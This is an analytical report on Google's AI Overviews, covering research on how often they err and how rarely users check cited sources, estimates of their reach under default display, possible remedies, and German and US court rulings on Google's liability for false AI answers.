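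People can also check an answer without clicking. The data analyst who read that there were no credible reports of Hulk Hogan's death only had to read the headline below it. Others might run a second search or go straight to a site they trust. In Pew's data, about 65% of visits to pages with a summary ended in another Google page or a site not listed in the results, and some of those visits could have been checks. Agarwal and Sen found no significant change in the number of searches, but their estimate, on an average of 98 searches, had a margin of error of about 17, so they could have missed a modest rise in follow-up searches.

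People may also click a link to buy something or to read more about an answer they already believe, so a click doesn't always mean they are checking the answer. Even readers who do check may be unable to confirm a claim from the cited pages, because Xu and colleagues found that some claims do not appear in any of them.

Agarwal and Sen found that hiding AI overviews added about 0.28 clicks per search among people comfortable with AI tools and 0.15 among the rest. Overviews also reduced clicks more among people who trust AI more, but this difference was less clear and could have been due to chance. If overviews reduced clicks mainly by reassuring trusting users, that difference should be clearer. The results fit a simpler explanation, that people used to AI tools get what they need from the overview and stop.

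The lost clicks are therefore good evidence that fewer people see the source pages, but weak evidence that overviews have made people less careful, because people probably seldom checked sources deliberately before overviews existed. How rarely people click cited links matters more here, because opening the cited page is the most direct way to discover that it doesn't support a claim. By any of these estimates, nearly everyone who sees an unsupported claim in an overview doesn't open the page cited for it.

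### When the model is wrong

Researchers can measure checking and belief more directly in an experiment where they know the right answer. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (2025), Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues at Microsoft Research asked 90 people to choose delivery vehicles by working out, in each of five tasks, which of two SUVs had more cargo space for its length. Some used a traditional search engine, and others a search tool built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

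In the first four tasks, the model was usually right, and both groups chose correctly more than 90% of the time. Across all five tasks, people with the AI tool took about half as long as the traditional searchers. In the fifth task, which involved a Toyota 4Runner, the model tended to give the cargo space with the seats up instead of folded down. In that task, 93% of the traditional searchers chose correctly, compared with 47% of those with the AI tool.

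Of the 51 people using the AI tool, 27 got the last task wrong, and 23 of those had asked only one question. Most of them had pasted the task into the search box. No one who received a wrong answer asked again about a particular vehicle or measurement, though another query would have taken seconds. The two groups rated the reliability of their results about equally, so those who had been misled apparently didn't know their answers were wrong.

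The 47% is not an estimate of how many people would spot an error in an AI Overview. Spatharioti and colleagues chose the last task because the model was likely to fail it, after four tasks that had mostly given participants reason to trust it. The tool showed no links or ordinary results, whereas a Google user might see the right cargo space further down the page. The error was also a plausible number on a subject most people know little about. An overview that recommended eating rocks would fool far fewer readers. But like the participants, people who read an AI Overview have little reason to check it, because a wrong answer looks just like a right one.

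### Citations and trust

Links can make readers less careful. For *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) asked a representative sample of 4,927 US adults to rate answers taken from Google's AI Overviews for accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness. The answers covered nine questions, including whether gun control reduces crime and how often adults need vaccines.

Adding references increased trust in the answers, and invalid references, such as broken links and invented sources, increased it as much as valid ones. The effect was stronger among people without a college degree and people who had never worked in technology.

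The experiment shows that people trust an answer more when it has citations, without finding out whether the citations are any good. It varied the citations but not the truth of the answers, so it does not show that a bad citation makes people believe a false claim. Citations significantly raised trust on only three of the nine topics, including inflation and whether AI will replace jobs, but not on vaccines or healthcare.

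Li and Aral also told some participants that the text came from AI and others that identical text came from traditional search. On average, people trusted it less when they thought AI had written it. If that is right, an honest label offers a little protection. But the result is shaky, because it was the only main finding whose statistical significance changed when the researchers repeated their analysis with a stricter method. People were also less willing to share the text with a friend when told it came from AI, and that result remained significant under the stricter method.

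People with more trust in the AI answers clicked more often and spent less time on the answers. This is only a correlation, but it is another reason not to treat a click as a sign of doubt.

### Summaries that change opinions

An overview can also influence people without containing an error. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), who are not the team that audited AI Overviews, tested this with 2,004 US adults in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*. Each participant saw a mock results page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. All pages on a topic had the same 12 results: four stressed benefits, four stressed harms and four were neutral.

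Most participants also saw a 100-word AI summary at the top or in the middle of the page. GPT-4o had written it from the 12 results, with instructions to mention only the benefits or only the harms, so it emphasized one side without adding new information.

| Shift towards the summary's side, in points on a six-point scale | Benefits summary | Harms summary |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the product or practice | 0.38 | 0.40 |
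| Intention to use it | 0.15 (could be chance) | 0.35 |
| Support for a related policy | 0.06 (could be chance) | 0.34 |

The shifts in attitude are modest, about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is enough to move someone from the middle of the group to roughly the 60th percentile. The effects on intentions and policy come mainly from the summaries of harms, but the difference between the two kinds of summary could be due to chance.

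The researchers chose the position of the summaries at random, so this study can test the effect of position itself, which the field experiment could not. Summaries at the top changed attitudes more than those in the middle, but position made no significant difference to intentions or policy support. Position itself therefore probably matters, though its additional effect on attitudes was small and clear only for the summaries of harms.

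Participants spent about as long on pages with a summary as on pages without one, which Xu, Dash and colleagues take as evidence that they paid equal attention in both conditions. But the pages with a summary had about 100 more words, so participants may have read the summary instead of some of the balanced results below it. That would help explain how the summary changed their views without adding new information.

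The study shows that a one-sided AI summary can influence readers, but it didn't test one written by a person. Any short, slanted paragraph, including a traditional featured snippet, might have had the same effect. Google's overviews are also usually less one-sided than those in the study. The participants had not chosen the topic and could not click on anything. They answered the questions right after seeing the page, so it is unknown whether reading about the benefits of raw milk would still affect their views a week later.

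## How default display multiplies the reach of errors

An error that misleads one reader in an experiment can reach millions when Google displays it above the results of an ordinary search. The case against default display usually has four steps:

1. Default display puts AI answers in front of far more people than would seek them out, including many who did not choose them.
2. People who see an answer at the top of the page are less likely to open a source that could correct it.
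3. Many people receive the same error.
4. Therefore even a modest error rate does widespread harm.

All four are plausible, and each has a good objection. The most serious objection is to the conclusion. Ordinary search misleads people too, so the number of wrong AI answers doesn't measure how many false beliefs they add.

### Counting the wrong answers

The number of errors that get through in a given period is a product of four factors:

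reach = searches × activation rate × error rate × share read and unchecked

Google said in March 2025 that it handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, as quoted in Graphite's *Five Percent*. That is about 571 million an hour. At the 9% error rate from Oumi's trivia test, the number of wrong AI answers depends heavily on which estimate is used for the activation rate, the share of searches for which an AI answer appears.

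| Activation rate | AI Overviews per hour | Wrong answers per hour | Read and unchecked, if that share is half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.7% (trending searches) | 78 million | 7 million | 3.5 million |
| 42% (people's own browsing) | 240 million | 22 million | 11 million |
| 67% (a curated set of US searches) | 382 million | 34 million | 17 million |

The half in the last column is a made-up figure, because nobody has measured that share. Chandler (2026), in *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, left that share out and assumed an activation rate of 50%. This gives 225 billion wrong answers a year, or about 26 million an hour.

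The figure of five trillion searches a year is probably too low by now. Aral and colleagues use 16 billion a day, or 5.8 trillion a year. According to Kanchwala's *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, reported in October 2026 the strongest growth in queries for five years.

The formula also counts each time a wrong answer is shown, so it can count the same person many times. If 2.5 billion people make 5 trillion searches a year, each makes about 2,000 on average. At the 42% activation rate, each person would see roughly 76 wrong answers a year, or one every five days. This is the same estimate as 22 million wrong answers an hour, though it sounds much less alarming.

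The 9% error rate is the weakest number in the calculation because it comes from deliberately hard trivia questions. The formula requires the error rate of the overviews people actually see, weighted by how often people type each query. At 2%, the middle row would fall to about 5 million wrong answers an hour, and at 15% it would rise to 36 million. The totals therefore illustrate the effect of scale and are not suitable as estimates.

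Multiplying an activation rate from one set of queries by an error rate from another has a further problem. Google says it shows an overview only where it has high confidence in the quality, so the searches that produce overviews may be the ones Google answers best. The only evidence on this is indirect. Across 19 topics, Xu and colleagues found no significant correlation between how often overviews appeared and how often the cited pages supported the overviews' claims. With 19 topics, they could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

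### Why activation rates run from 8% to 88%

Published estimates of how often AI overviews appear differ so much mainly because researchers tested different searches. The highest is from Semrush, which sells search-marketing data and found overviews for 88% of the commercial keywords it tracks. Rijo (2026), in *Google AI Overviews now hit 88% of tracked commercial keywords, Semrush finds*, adds that the share for keywords about reviews rose from 30% to 89% in a year.

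| Searches tested | Date | Share with an AI Overview |
|---|---|---|
| Trending topics (Grossman and colleagues) | December 2025 | 8.1% |
| Trending US searches (Xu and colleagues) | March–April 2026 | 13.7% |
| Participants' own desktop searches (Agarwal and Sen) | January–February 2026 | 42% |
| Logged queries from real users (Grossman and colleagues) | December 2025 | 51.5% |
| Older queries, mostly questions, run in the US (Aral and colleagues) | August–September 2025 | 67% |
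| Commercial keywords (Rijo) | Published October 2026 | 88% |

Trending searches get few overviews partly because they are new. Grossman and colleagues saw overviews for 4.8% of queries that began trending in the previous five days and 12.7% of older ones, which fits Google's stated caution about breaking news. Trending searches are also short. Two-word queries made up 41% of Xu and colleagues' sample, and only 3.4% of them produced an overview.

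The curated set is at the other extreme because of what went into it. Aral and colleagues drew most of their queries from collections of questions that people had asked Google, Microsoft's search engine and the question-and-answer site Quora. Two-thirds of their queries were questions, compared with 8% of the trending ones. Xu and colleagues found overviews for 64.7% of questions and 9.5% of other queries. Applying those two rates to the mix that Aral and colleagues used gives

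0.665 × 64.7% + 0.335 × 9.5% ≈ 46%

The share of questions alone could therefore account for about 60% of the gap between 13.7% and 67%. This estimate is rough because the two teams defined questions differently. The curated queries are also years old, which probably explains some of the rest, since Google has had time to find good pages for them.

The 42% is the best of these numbers for estimating reach because it counts every search as often as people made it, including searches for a bank's name just to get to its website. Agarwal and Sen attribute the gap between their rate and the 67% to the kinds of query. Commercial figures from the following summer are close to their rate. Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026) gives about 43% from Similarweb, a web-traffic company, and about 48% from Semrush. Constantin's *AI search is fragmenting,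 ageing and filling with ads* (2026) reports a Similarweb figure of nearly four in ten US searches.

The 42% figure leaves out phone searches because all the participants used desktop computers. The search analyst Rand Fishkin told PPC Land about another desktop panel, "We're missing the two-thirds of searches that happen on mobile." But the device itself may not matter much here, since the rate for logged queries went from 51.5% to 52.2% when Grossman and colleagues switched from a simulated phone to a simulated desktop. The larger uncertainty is whether people search for different things on their phones.

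### Who sees the most overviews

People who type questions see far more overviews than people who type keywords. In the trending data, 84.3% of queries beginning with "how" produced an overview, compared with 73.4% for "why", 47.9% for "who" and 39.8% for "did". Among queries that were not questions, the rate rose with length, from 9.9% for single words to 38.7% for six words or more.

The sevenfold gap in overview rates between questions and other searches in the trending data must come mostly from what people want to know, not from whether they phrase it as a question. When Grossman and colleagues rewrote 1,000 questions as keywords, so that "when was the first cell phone call made" became "first cell phone call", the rate fell only from 86.2% to 76.5%. Someone who types a football team's name, by contrast, may want the score, the fixtures or the club's website, and a single written answer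 is no use for most of those.

Xu and colleagues suggest that people who phrase searches as questions tend to know less about the subject and to depend more on the answer. If so, default display shows the most overviews to the people least able to spot an error. Their suggestion is reasonable, and earlier research on search habits supports it, but their software recorded nothing about users. Questions also produced only 36% of the overviews in their data, because few of the trending searches were questions.

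Exposure to overviews also varies by subject, from 3.5% of trending searches on beauty and fashion to 46.1% on hobbies and leisure. Google evidently limits overviews much more on politics (7.5%) than on health (26.6%). The health figure depends on which queries are counted, since Aral and colleagues found overviews for 58% of health searches worldwide in 2025.

### From seven countries to 229

Google can raise the activation rate without any change in what people search for. Aral and colleagues ran the same 11,372 queries in late 2024 and again in 2025. In the United States, the share with an overview rose from 42% to 67%. (This 42% is unrelated to the 42% from real browsing in 2026.) Because the queries were identical, the rise must be due to Google's policies or technology, or to changes in the web, and not to users asking more questions.

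Over the same period, the number of countries and territories with overviews rose from seven to 229. In most countries that had them, 55% to 70% of the queries produced one. Exceptions included Iceland, at 7.4%, and Somalia, at 8.3%. France, Turkey, Iran, China and Cuba had no overviews, but Google launched them in France on 22 July 2026.

These figures measure availability better than exposure. Aral and colleagues sent every query in English, with the location set to each country in turn. Most people in Ukraine or Rwanda presumably search in other languages, and Google may show overviews for those searches more or less often. In 2024, the researchers tested only the seven countries where they understood overviews to be available, so that year's count of seven is not a worldwide measurement. They added the other 236 places a year later.

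### The rise in Covid answers

The largest change was in searches about Covid, where the share that produced an overview rose from 1% in 2024 to 66% in 2025. Aral and colleagues attribute the rise to politics. They write that under President Biden, the White House pressed platforms to control Covid misinformation, and Google's AI almost never answered Covid searches. On the first day of his second term, in January 2025, Donald Trump signed an executive order condemning that policy, and "almost overnight" exposure to AI answers on Covid rose by 5,600%.

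Their data can't show that the change happened "almost overnight". They collected results in October and November 2024 and again in August and September 2025, with nothing in between, so the change could have come at any point in about ten months. The sample is also small, with 74 Covid queries run in seven countries, or 518 searches per round. The published percentages are consistent with about six overviews in the first round and 342 in the second. An increase that size is certainly real, but the "5,600%" figure is so large mainly because the starting number was close to zero.

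The evidence for a deliberate decision by Google is much stronger than the evidence for a political motive. In 2024, 51% of other health searches in those countries produced an overview, but only 1% of Covid searches did, which looks like a special block. By 2025 the rate had risen to about 72% for other health searches and was nearly as high for Covid, so Google seems to have removed the block.

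Google could have done so because Covid was no longer a fast-moving emergency by 2025, because it had newer models, or because it was expanding overviews on every subject the researchers measured. The order dealt with what the government says to platforms and did not require Google to answer anything. The legal part of the argument is weak as well. Aral and colleagues write that the Supreme Court, in *Murthy v. Missouri*, largely upheld the president's right to set such a policy. But the court dismissed the challenge because the plaintiffs had no standing to sue, and it never ruled on whether the government's pressure on platforms was lawful.

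Politics may still have played a part, since a company that fears criticism for Covid misinformation has a reason to limit AI answers on the subject. Monthly data and a comparison with other topics that the order affected would help test this. If answers about disputed elections had appeared in the same weeks as answers about Covid, the political explanation would be much more plausible.

One company went from showing AI answers for almost no searches about Covid, a sensitive health topic, to showing them for two-thirds. Outsiders learned of the change only because a research team happened to have run the same queries before. The new answers were also harder to check, because only 50% of them displayed references, compared with 92% of other AI answers.

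### Default use and chosen use

Calculating how much default display multiplies reach requires knowing how many people would see AI answers if they had to ask for them, but nobody has measured that for overviews. AI Mode, which users normally have to enter, is a rough substitute. It accounted for 6.8% of searches in Similarweb's October 2026 data, according to *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews* (Goodwin, 2026). Similarweb's figure for overviews that July was about 43%, or about six times as high. With the same 9% error rate, AI answers on 6.8% of searches would produce about 3.5 million wrong answers an hour instead of 22 million.

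That sixfold gap is uncertain because the two figures come from different months and AI Mode was growing fast. Goodwin also attributes AI Mode's growth to AI Overviews, so much of the "chosen" use probably began with an answer that Google displayed by default. Independent demand could be well below 6.8%.

Other measures give very different ratios. *How AI Mode is changing the way people search in the U.S.*, a Google post (Mohan, 2026), reports that AI Mode had more than a billion monthly users in May 2026 and that its queries had more than doubled every quarter. Overviews had about 2.5 billion monthly users a few weeks later, roughly two and a half times as many. Monthly counts make the gap look small because someone who opens AI Mode once counts the same as someone who uses it all day. At the other extreme, PPC Land reports that the analytics firm Datos found AI Mode made up 0.06% of US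 desktop "events" in December 2025. That figure comes from a different panel at an earlier date, and events are not the same as searches.

AI Mode is also an imperfect stand-in for an optional overview because it replaces the whole results page, which many participants disliked when Agarwal and Sen made them use it. An overview that people could open with a button on the ordinary results page would probably get more use than AI Mode does, and one they had to turn on deep in a menu would probably get less. If the products keep merging, as Haynes expects, there will soon be no separate product that users choose to compare with.

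So default display clearly increases reach, probably several times over, but no one can put a reliable number on it.

### Whether users had a choice

Defenders of default display can reply that nobody has to use Google, and that those who do can avoid the overviews. Adding "-AI" to a query removes them, as does the "Web" filter. *You Can't Turn Off Google's AI Search, But You Can Avoid It* (Corbett, 2026) describes two workarounds that let users avoid much of the AI material.

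This reply is weaker than it sounds because the workarounds help only people who know about them. Tangermann (2026) reports in *It's Awful That Google Won't Just Let Users Turn Off AI Overviews* that in November 2026 Google still offered no switch to turn overviews off, and that it kept this position in a dispute over schools. The Los Angeles school district blocked the overviews with a third-party filter. Bonggolto (2026), in *LAUSD blocks Google AI Overviews for students over privacy and accuracy concerns*, calls it the largest district to defy Google's policy. If a school system needs outside software to avoid the overviews, it is hard to argue that everyone who sees one has chosen it.

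But people who did not choose AI overviews may still be happy to have them. When software hid the overviews in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, few participants reported noticing a change, which is some evidence that most people neither asked for overviews nor much mind them. Default display can spread errors even among people who like it.

### Whether default display displaces checking

One could object that the overviews displaced little checking, since more than half of these searches ended without a click to an outside site even when the overviews were hidden.

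Google also disputes that clicks have fallen. Google's *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* describes total clicks from its ordinary results as "relatively stable" from year to year. This could be true even if each overview reduces clicks, as long as people search more. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, people who saw overviews averaged 0.52 clicks per search across all their searches, including those without overviews, while people who did not see them averaged 0.64. To match the second group's total clicks, the first group would have had to make 23% more searches. The two groups made about the same number, although the two-week experiment may have been too short for habits to change.

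Even if total clicks stayed stable, extra clicks on other searches wouldn't help someone who has just read a wrong answer find the right one. A second search could, but there is little sign that people are replacing clicks with follow-up searches. On the Datos desktop panel, the share of US searches that people reworded and resubmitted held steady at 15% to 16% in early 2026, according to PPC Land.

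Overviews also seem to reduce visits to outside pages more among older users than younger ones. Hiding overviews added about 0.32 clicks per search among participants over 37 and 0.18 among younger participants.

The claim about checking therefore survives in a reduced form, because what default display mostly removes is chance encounters with a source.

### Whether many people receive the same error

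Every copy of a printed encyclopedia contains the same errors, but an overview's sources and wording change with the run, the device and small edits to the query. If two people ask the same question, one may get a right answer and the other a wrong one.

This is a good objection to the word "same", but it doesn't change the total. Suppose a million people ask 100 different questions, with 10,000 people asking each one. If nine of the questions always get a wrong answer, 90,000 people receive one. If every question gets a wrong answer 9% of the time, the expected number is still 90,000.

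When everyone gets the same wrong answer, people in the same family or office can't correct one another, and the error can start to look like common knowledge. But an error that everyone sees is also easy to reproduce and report, as with the advice to put glue on pizza, so Google can remove it. An error that appears only some of the time is harder to reproduce. A user who complains may find that the answer has changed, and Google can't easily confirm a fix.

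During popular events, many people search for the same thing within hours, and AI overviews may also appear more often. In data from Xu and colleagues, query volume was nearly double the daily average on 2 April 2026, when the Artemis II mission launched, and overviews appeared for 32.1% of queries instead of the usual 13.7%. The rate was 22.3% on 16 March, the day after the Oscars ceremony. They found no general tendency for busier topics to get more overviews, so these days may be exceptions. Still, a mistake about a polling place or a contaminated water supply on such a day could mislead many people before anyone corrected it.

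Ordinary search also sends many people to the same source. When the overview at the top of the results was hidden, 38% of all clicks to outside sites went to the first ordinary result, so an error there would reach many readers.

### Ordinary search also misleads people

The main objection is that a person who believes a wrong overview might have believed a wrong web page instead. Any estimate of the harm from default display must therefore exclude the errors people would have believed without it.

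Let N be the number of searches that show an overview, and let r be the share of searchers who rely on the overview instead of the ordinary results. Of those who rely on an overview, a share *a* end up with a false belief. Of those who rely on ordinary results, a share *o* do. Then:

false beliefs with overviews = N × [r × a + (1 − r) × o]

false beliefs without overviews = N × o

net effect = N × r × (a − o)

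Default display therefore reduces error whenever *a* is smaller than *o*, no matter how many wrong answers Google produces. *N* and *r* determine only the size of the benefit or damage.

Suppose that 240 million overviews appear each hour and 60% of searchers rely on them. If 9% of overviews are wrong and readers catch a tenth of the errors, *a* is 8.1%, and about 12 million people an hour come away with a false belief from an overview. Suppose also that people who use ordinary results catch a quarter of the errors they meet, because they can see who wrote the page. All these numbers are invented except the 240 million and the 9%.

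| How often ordinary results would have given a wrong answer | *o*, after readers catch a quarter | Net effect of overviews per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 6.0% | 3.0 million more false beliefs |
| 10.8% | 8.1% | No change |
| 12% | 9.0% | 1.3 million fewer |
| 20% | 15.0% | 9.9 million fewer |

Overviews leave the same 12 million people with a false belief in every row, but they do harm in the first row and a great deal of good in the last. The break-even point is above 9% because readers catch more errors in ordinary results. To offset this, an overview has to be somewhat more accurate than the pages it replaces.

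Nobody has measured *a* and *o* for the same real searches, and the closest evidence is mixed. In the car-buying experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues, when the model was likely to be wrong, the share of people who chose correctly was 46 percentage points lower with AI search than with ordinary search. If that gap applied to the 9% of searches where an overview is wrong, overviews would cause about four extra mistakes in every 100 searches. To offset those mistakes, overviews would have to raise the share of people who are right by about 4.6 percentage points on the other 91 searches. The experiment found no such gain on tasks where the model was usually right, but those facts were easy to find by ordinary search.

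In a study of Chinese search logs by Liu, Feng and colleagues, AI answers to questions whose correct answer was "no" were often wrong, but less often than a simulated user who relied on the ordinary links. Showing the AI answer would probably have reduced the number of false beliefs on those questions.

The comparison of source quality is also mixed. On trending health searches, 27% of the links on Google's first page led to social platforms, compared with 11% of the links in overviews. For science searches, the figures were 56% and 15%. Someone who browses the whole page would do better with the overview's sources. But most people click near the top, where the ordinary results come from slightly more credible websites than the overview's links.

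The net effect almost certainly varies by type of search. Overviews probably help most when the ordinary results are a jumble of forum posts, with a few good pages that answer the question. They probably do the most harm when the top result is an official page that nearly everyone would have opened and understood, such as a government page listing a tax deadline. An average over all searches could hide large effects in both directions.

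The formula also leaves out people who give up without finding an answer. Suppose that without overviews, 70 of 100 searchers end up with a true belief, 8 with a false one and 22 with none, and that with overviews the numbers are 86, 9 and 5. That is one more false belief and 16 more true ones. This is an obvious improvement when the question is about a film's release date, but it may not be when the question is about a drug dose, because some of the 22 people who found nothing would have phoned a pharmacist.

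## Ways to reduce the errors or their reach

Removing an AI Overview removes its correct statements along with the false ones and leaves searchers to rely on the results Google ranks below it. How much removal helps therefore depends on the quality of those results. Few remedies have been tested on searchers.

| Remedy | What it changes | Evidence from users |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold answers on risky topics | How often an answer appears | Indirect: hiding all overviews did not lower satisfaction |
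| Place the answer lower | How many people read it | One randomised experiment, with a small effect on attitudes |
| Put the answer behind a click | How many people read it | None |
| Decline when evidence is thin | How often the answer is wrong | None: tested on models only |
| Check claims before display | How often the answer is wrong | None: auditors use the method afterwards |
| Link each claim to a passage | How easily a reader can check | None: proposed |
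| Mark low confidence | How easily a reader can check | Tested: reduced over-reliance |
| Mark disagreement | How easily a reader can check | None: proposed |
| Make Google liable | Who pays for the harm | Court orders, but no measured effect on errors |

### Showing fewer answers, or showing them later

Google already withholds overviews on some topics, as it apparently did for Covid in 2024. This takes little effort and stops errors that nobody has discovered yet. But how risky a topic is doesn't reliably indicate whether the ordinary results would do better. A block on health queries would remove the overview both from a search for a common drug's dose, which may bring up a national health service first, and from a search about an obscure supplement, which may bring up only sellers.

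In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, people reported being no less satisfied when the overviews were hidden, so users seem to lose little. They also clicked on advertisements about as often, so Google's short-term advertising income might not fall much.

Google can start or stop withholding AI answers on a topic without telling anyone. Aral and colleagues argue that such decisions will stay hidden unless companies are required to disclose them. A public list of restricted topics, with the dates of changes, would at least let outsiders check whether Google treats similar subjects alike.

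Moving the overview down the page is a milder version of the same remedy. The best evidence for it is the mock-search experiment described earlier, in which one-sided summaries shifted attitudes slightly more when they appeared at the top of the page than in the middle. This suggests some benefit, but not a large one.

Putting the AI answer behind a button would probably reduce the number of people who see its errors. If a fifth of searchers pressed the button (an invented figure), four-fifths of the answers would go unread, including correct ones. The people who pressed it would at least know they had asked for an AI answer.

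### Declining to answer, and checking before display

A search system could check the retrieved pages before showing an AI answer, and show only the ordinary links if none of the pages contained the answer or if they all came from one publisher. Unlike rules based on topic, this approach would take into account how much evidence exists for the particular question.

In the first SimpleQA results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer far more often than GPT-4o. It gave 25 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions, but also nine fewer right ones. This is only a rough guide to the effect of declining, because the models differed in other ways too. Most people would accept that tradeoff for a question about a drug dose, but perhaps not for one about a film's release date.

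When an AI search tool declines to answer, it should describe only its search, as in "no reliable page found". If it says more than that, the refusal can itself contain a false claim, as the overview about Hulk Hogan's death did.

Google could also compare each finished sentence with the cited pages and delete any claims they don't support. Xu and colleagues used an ordinary commercial model to make the same comparison in their audit. At the rate of unsupported claims they found, a typical overview of 13 claims would lose one or two.

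This check would take computing time on every search and would delete some true claims, perhaps including a sensible warning the model learned in training. It would also pass any falsehood that a bad page supports, so checking the retrieved claims themselves is a separate defence. Google may already run a similar check before it displays an overview, but if so, many errors still get through.

### Making answers easier to check

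In Google's AI overviews, a link often applies to a whole section. Aral and colleagues want every nontrivial claim to link to the passage that supports it, so that readers can reach the evidence in one click. They suggest this could encourage deeper research.

Claim-level citations, which link each claim to a supporting passage, seem unlikely to get many more readers to check sources. People open a cited link in only about three of every 100 searches with an AI overview, and more precise links wouldn't give them a reason to start. In Li and Aral's experiment, invalid references raised trust as much as valid ones, so a precise-looking link to the wrong passage might do harm. The stronger argument for claim-level citations is that they would make errors easier for software and auditors to find. For example, software could flag a claim with no matching passage before anybody read it.

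Marking low-confidence text has better support. Aral and colleagues write that confidence highlighting and "contested claim" badges have been shown to reduce over-reliance without slowing people down. They cite the Microsoft team that ran the car-buying experiment, which seems to have tested highlighting but not badges. This is some evidence that people pay attention when a tool marks doubtful text, at least in an experiment about comparing products.

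Highlighting is only as reliable as the confidence estimate behind it. A model that copies a planted claim from several agreeing pages may assign it high confidence. If Google marked half of every overview, readers would presumably learn to ignore the marks.

Badges that flag disagreement would have helped the parents who got one answer from an AI overview and a different one from the featured snippet below it. But the badges could also make a settled question look open, as some overviews did with conspiracy theories about 15-minute cities.

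Aral and colleagues also propose diversity quotas, so that answers do not keep relying on the same few websites. Quotas might help on disputed subjects, but on a factual question with one authoritative source, they would add weaker sources.

### What users and publishers can control

As of November 2026, users had workarounds for avoiding AI Overviews but no switch to turn them off permanently. A switch is feasible, because the browser extension in Agarwal and Sen's experiment removed overviews as the page loaded. Adding one would be fair to people who dislike overviews, but it would probably not reduce the reach of errors much, because most users never change a default.

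Publishers have more control than they did a year ago because of a Search Console switch introduced in June 2026, alongside a binding requirement from the British competition regulator.

Agarwal and Sen doubt that an opt-out solves the publishers' problem. The overview still appears, drawn from other sites' pages, and still makes searchers less likely to visit any website. They also worry that opting out of AI Overviews could hurt a site's ordinary ranking in the long run, although Google has promised that it won't.

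Opting out could make the answers less accurate, because Google would have poorer material to write from if careful publishers left and careless ones stayed. Agarwal and Sen discuss paying publishers instead, either for each citation or through licences. Payment might keep good sources available, but large publishers could negotiate better terms than small ones, and a payment per citation wouldn't replace the subscribers and direct readers that a visit can bring.

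The European Commission opened a formal antitrust investigation in December 2025 into Google's use of publishers' content for AI. Xu and colleagues cite both the Commission and the British regulator as examples of scrutiny prompted by the loss of traffic and revenue. At least half of the pages cited in the overviews they studied carried display advertising, so publishers often lose income when they lose a visit. These disputes are about competition, so Google could satisfy both regulators without reducing the number of factual errors.

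### The Munich ruling

An opt-out doesn't help someone whom an overview falsely accuses, because the text comes from other people's websites. That person's main remedy is to sue. On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich ordered Google to stop making false statements about two related publishing companies (LG München I, 2026). The news spread in June, and *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) gives the date of the ruling as 12 June.

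The case began with a search in January for one company's name and the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The overview opened with a yes and described the company as known for dubious practices, such as luring customers into subscription traps and frequently changing its name. The first source it cited was a law firm's warning about somebody else, which mentioned neither publisher.

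On 2 February the publishers complained by email. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and directed the publishers to an online form, which they filled in. A search on 10 February still produced a similar text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. At some point the overviews changed, and later ones included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious business.

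Google's main defence was that it runs a search engine, which only displays other people's information. Under earlier German rulings, a search engine has to act only once somebody alerts it to an obvious violation. The Munich judges decided that the overview was Google's own statement, so those rulings did not apply. They gave several reasons:

- The overview evaluated the results in its own words and under its own headings, and even advised readers what to do.
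- It contained claims that none of the linked pages made, including the connection between the publishers and the other business.
- Google chose to offer the AI, and only Google can influence its algorithms.

German law is lenient towards search engines because the country's highest civil court reasoned that the internet is unusable without them and that they cannot investigate pages written by strangers. The Munich court answered that ordinary links already make the internet usable. Google can also compare an overview with its sources without contacting anyone.

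Google argued that users know they should check AI answers and can do so through the links. The court disagreed, noting that a newspaper is liable for a false headline even if the article corrects it. It added that overviews would be much less useful if everyone had to verify them. This reasoning fits the evidence that hardly anyone opens the links.

Holding Google responsible also made practical sense, because otherwise nobody would be liable for the claimed connection to the other business. None of the linked websites had made that claim, so the publishers could not sue them over it.

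The ruling is narrower than some headlines implied. It is an interim injunction with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach, it awards no damages, and the court rejected part of the publishers' request. The court also suggested that Google's duty to check might begin only when someone complains, but it did not have to decide this because the publishers had complained. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Grünecker, suggests that the duty to investigate complaints may matter more in practice than the question of authorship.

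Google said it would appeal. In a statement quoted by Security Management, a spokesperson said the "overwhelming majority" of overviews are accurate and the decision was not yet final. No appeal decision appears to have been published by early December 2026.

### A different answer in Berlin

Four days after the Munich ruling, another German court described the same product differently. A perfume distributor had asked LG Berlin II (2026) to stop Google from naming the distributor's brands in AI answers that listed cheap imitations. The court refused, holding that a reasonably attentive user sees an overview as a new format for search results and that Google neither adopts nor steers the content.

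The courts disagree about what an overview is, and a higher court may have to choose between their views. But the two decisions don't directly conflict in law, because the Berlin case was about trademarks. The court had to decide whether Google was using the brands in its own commercial communication, and nobody claimed that the answers were false.

The Munich court described the facts more accurately than the Berlin court. The Berlin judges wrote that the result depends exclusively on which published information fits the query, but in the audit by Xu and colleagues, 7% of claims appeared in none of the cited pages that the software could read. Google also designs the ranking and the model, even if it doesn't pick the sources for each answer by hand.

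Grünecker prefers the Berlin approach and warns that broad liability could make companies too restrictive. To avoid liability, Google might withhold every overview about whether a business is a scam, including accurate ones that protect people from fraud.

Liability also discourages only some errors. A company notices when an overview calls it a fraud, and it has a reason to sue. Giving the wrong year for a museum's opening harms nobody's reputation, and a patient who follows bad dietary advice may never learn that it was bad. Lawsuits are therefore likely to improve answers about named people and businesses much more than answers about health.

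### Cases in the United States

No American court seems to have decided whether Google is liable for a false AI Overview. The closest case is a lawsuit by Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*, customers cancelled contracts in late 2024 after reading in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general, although the government had never sued it.

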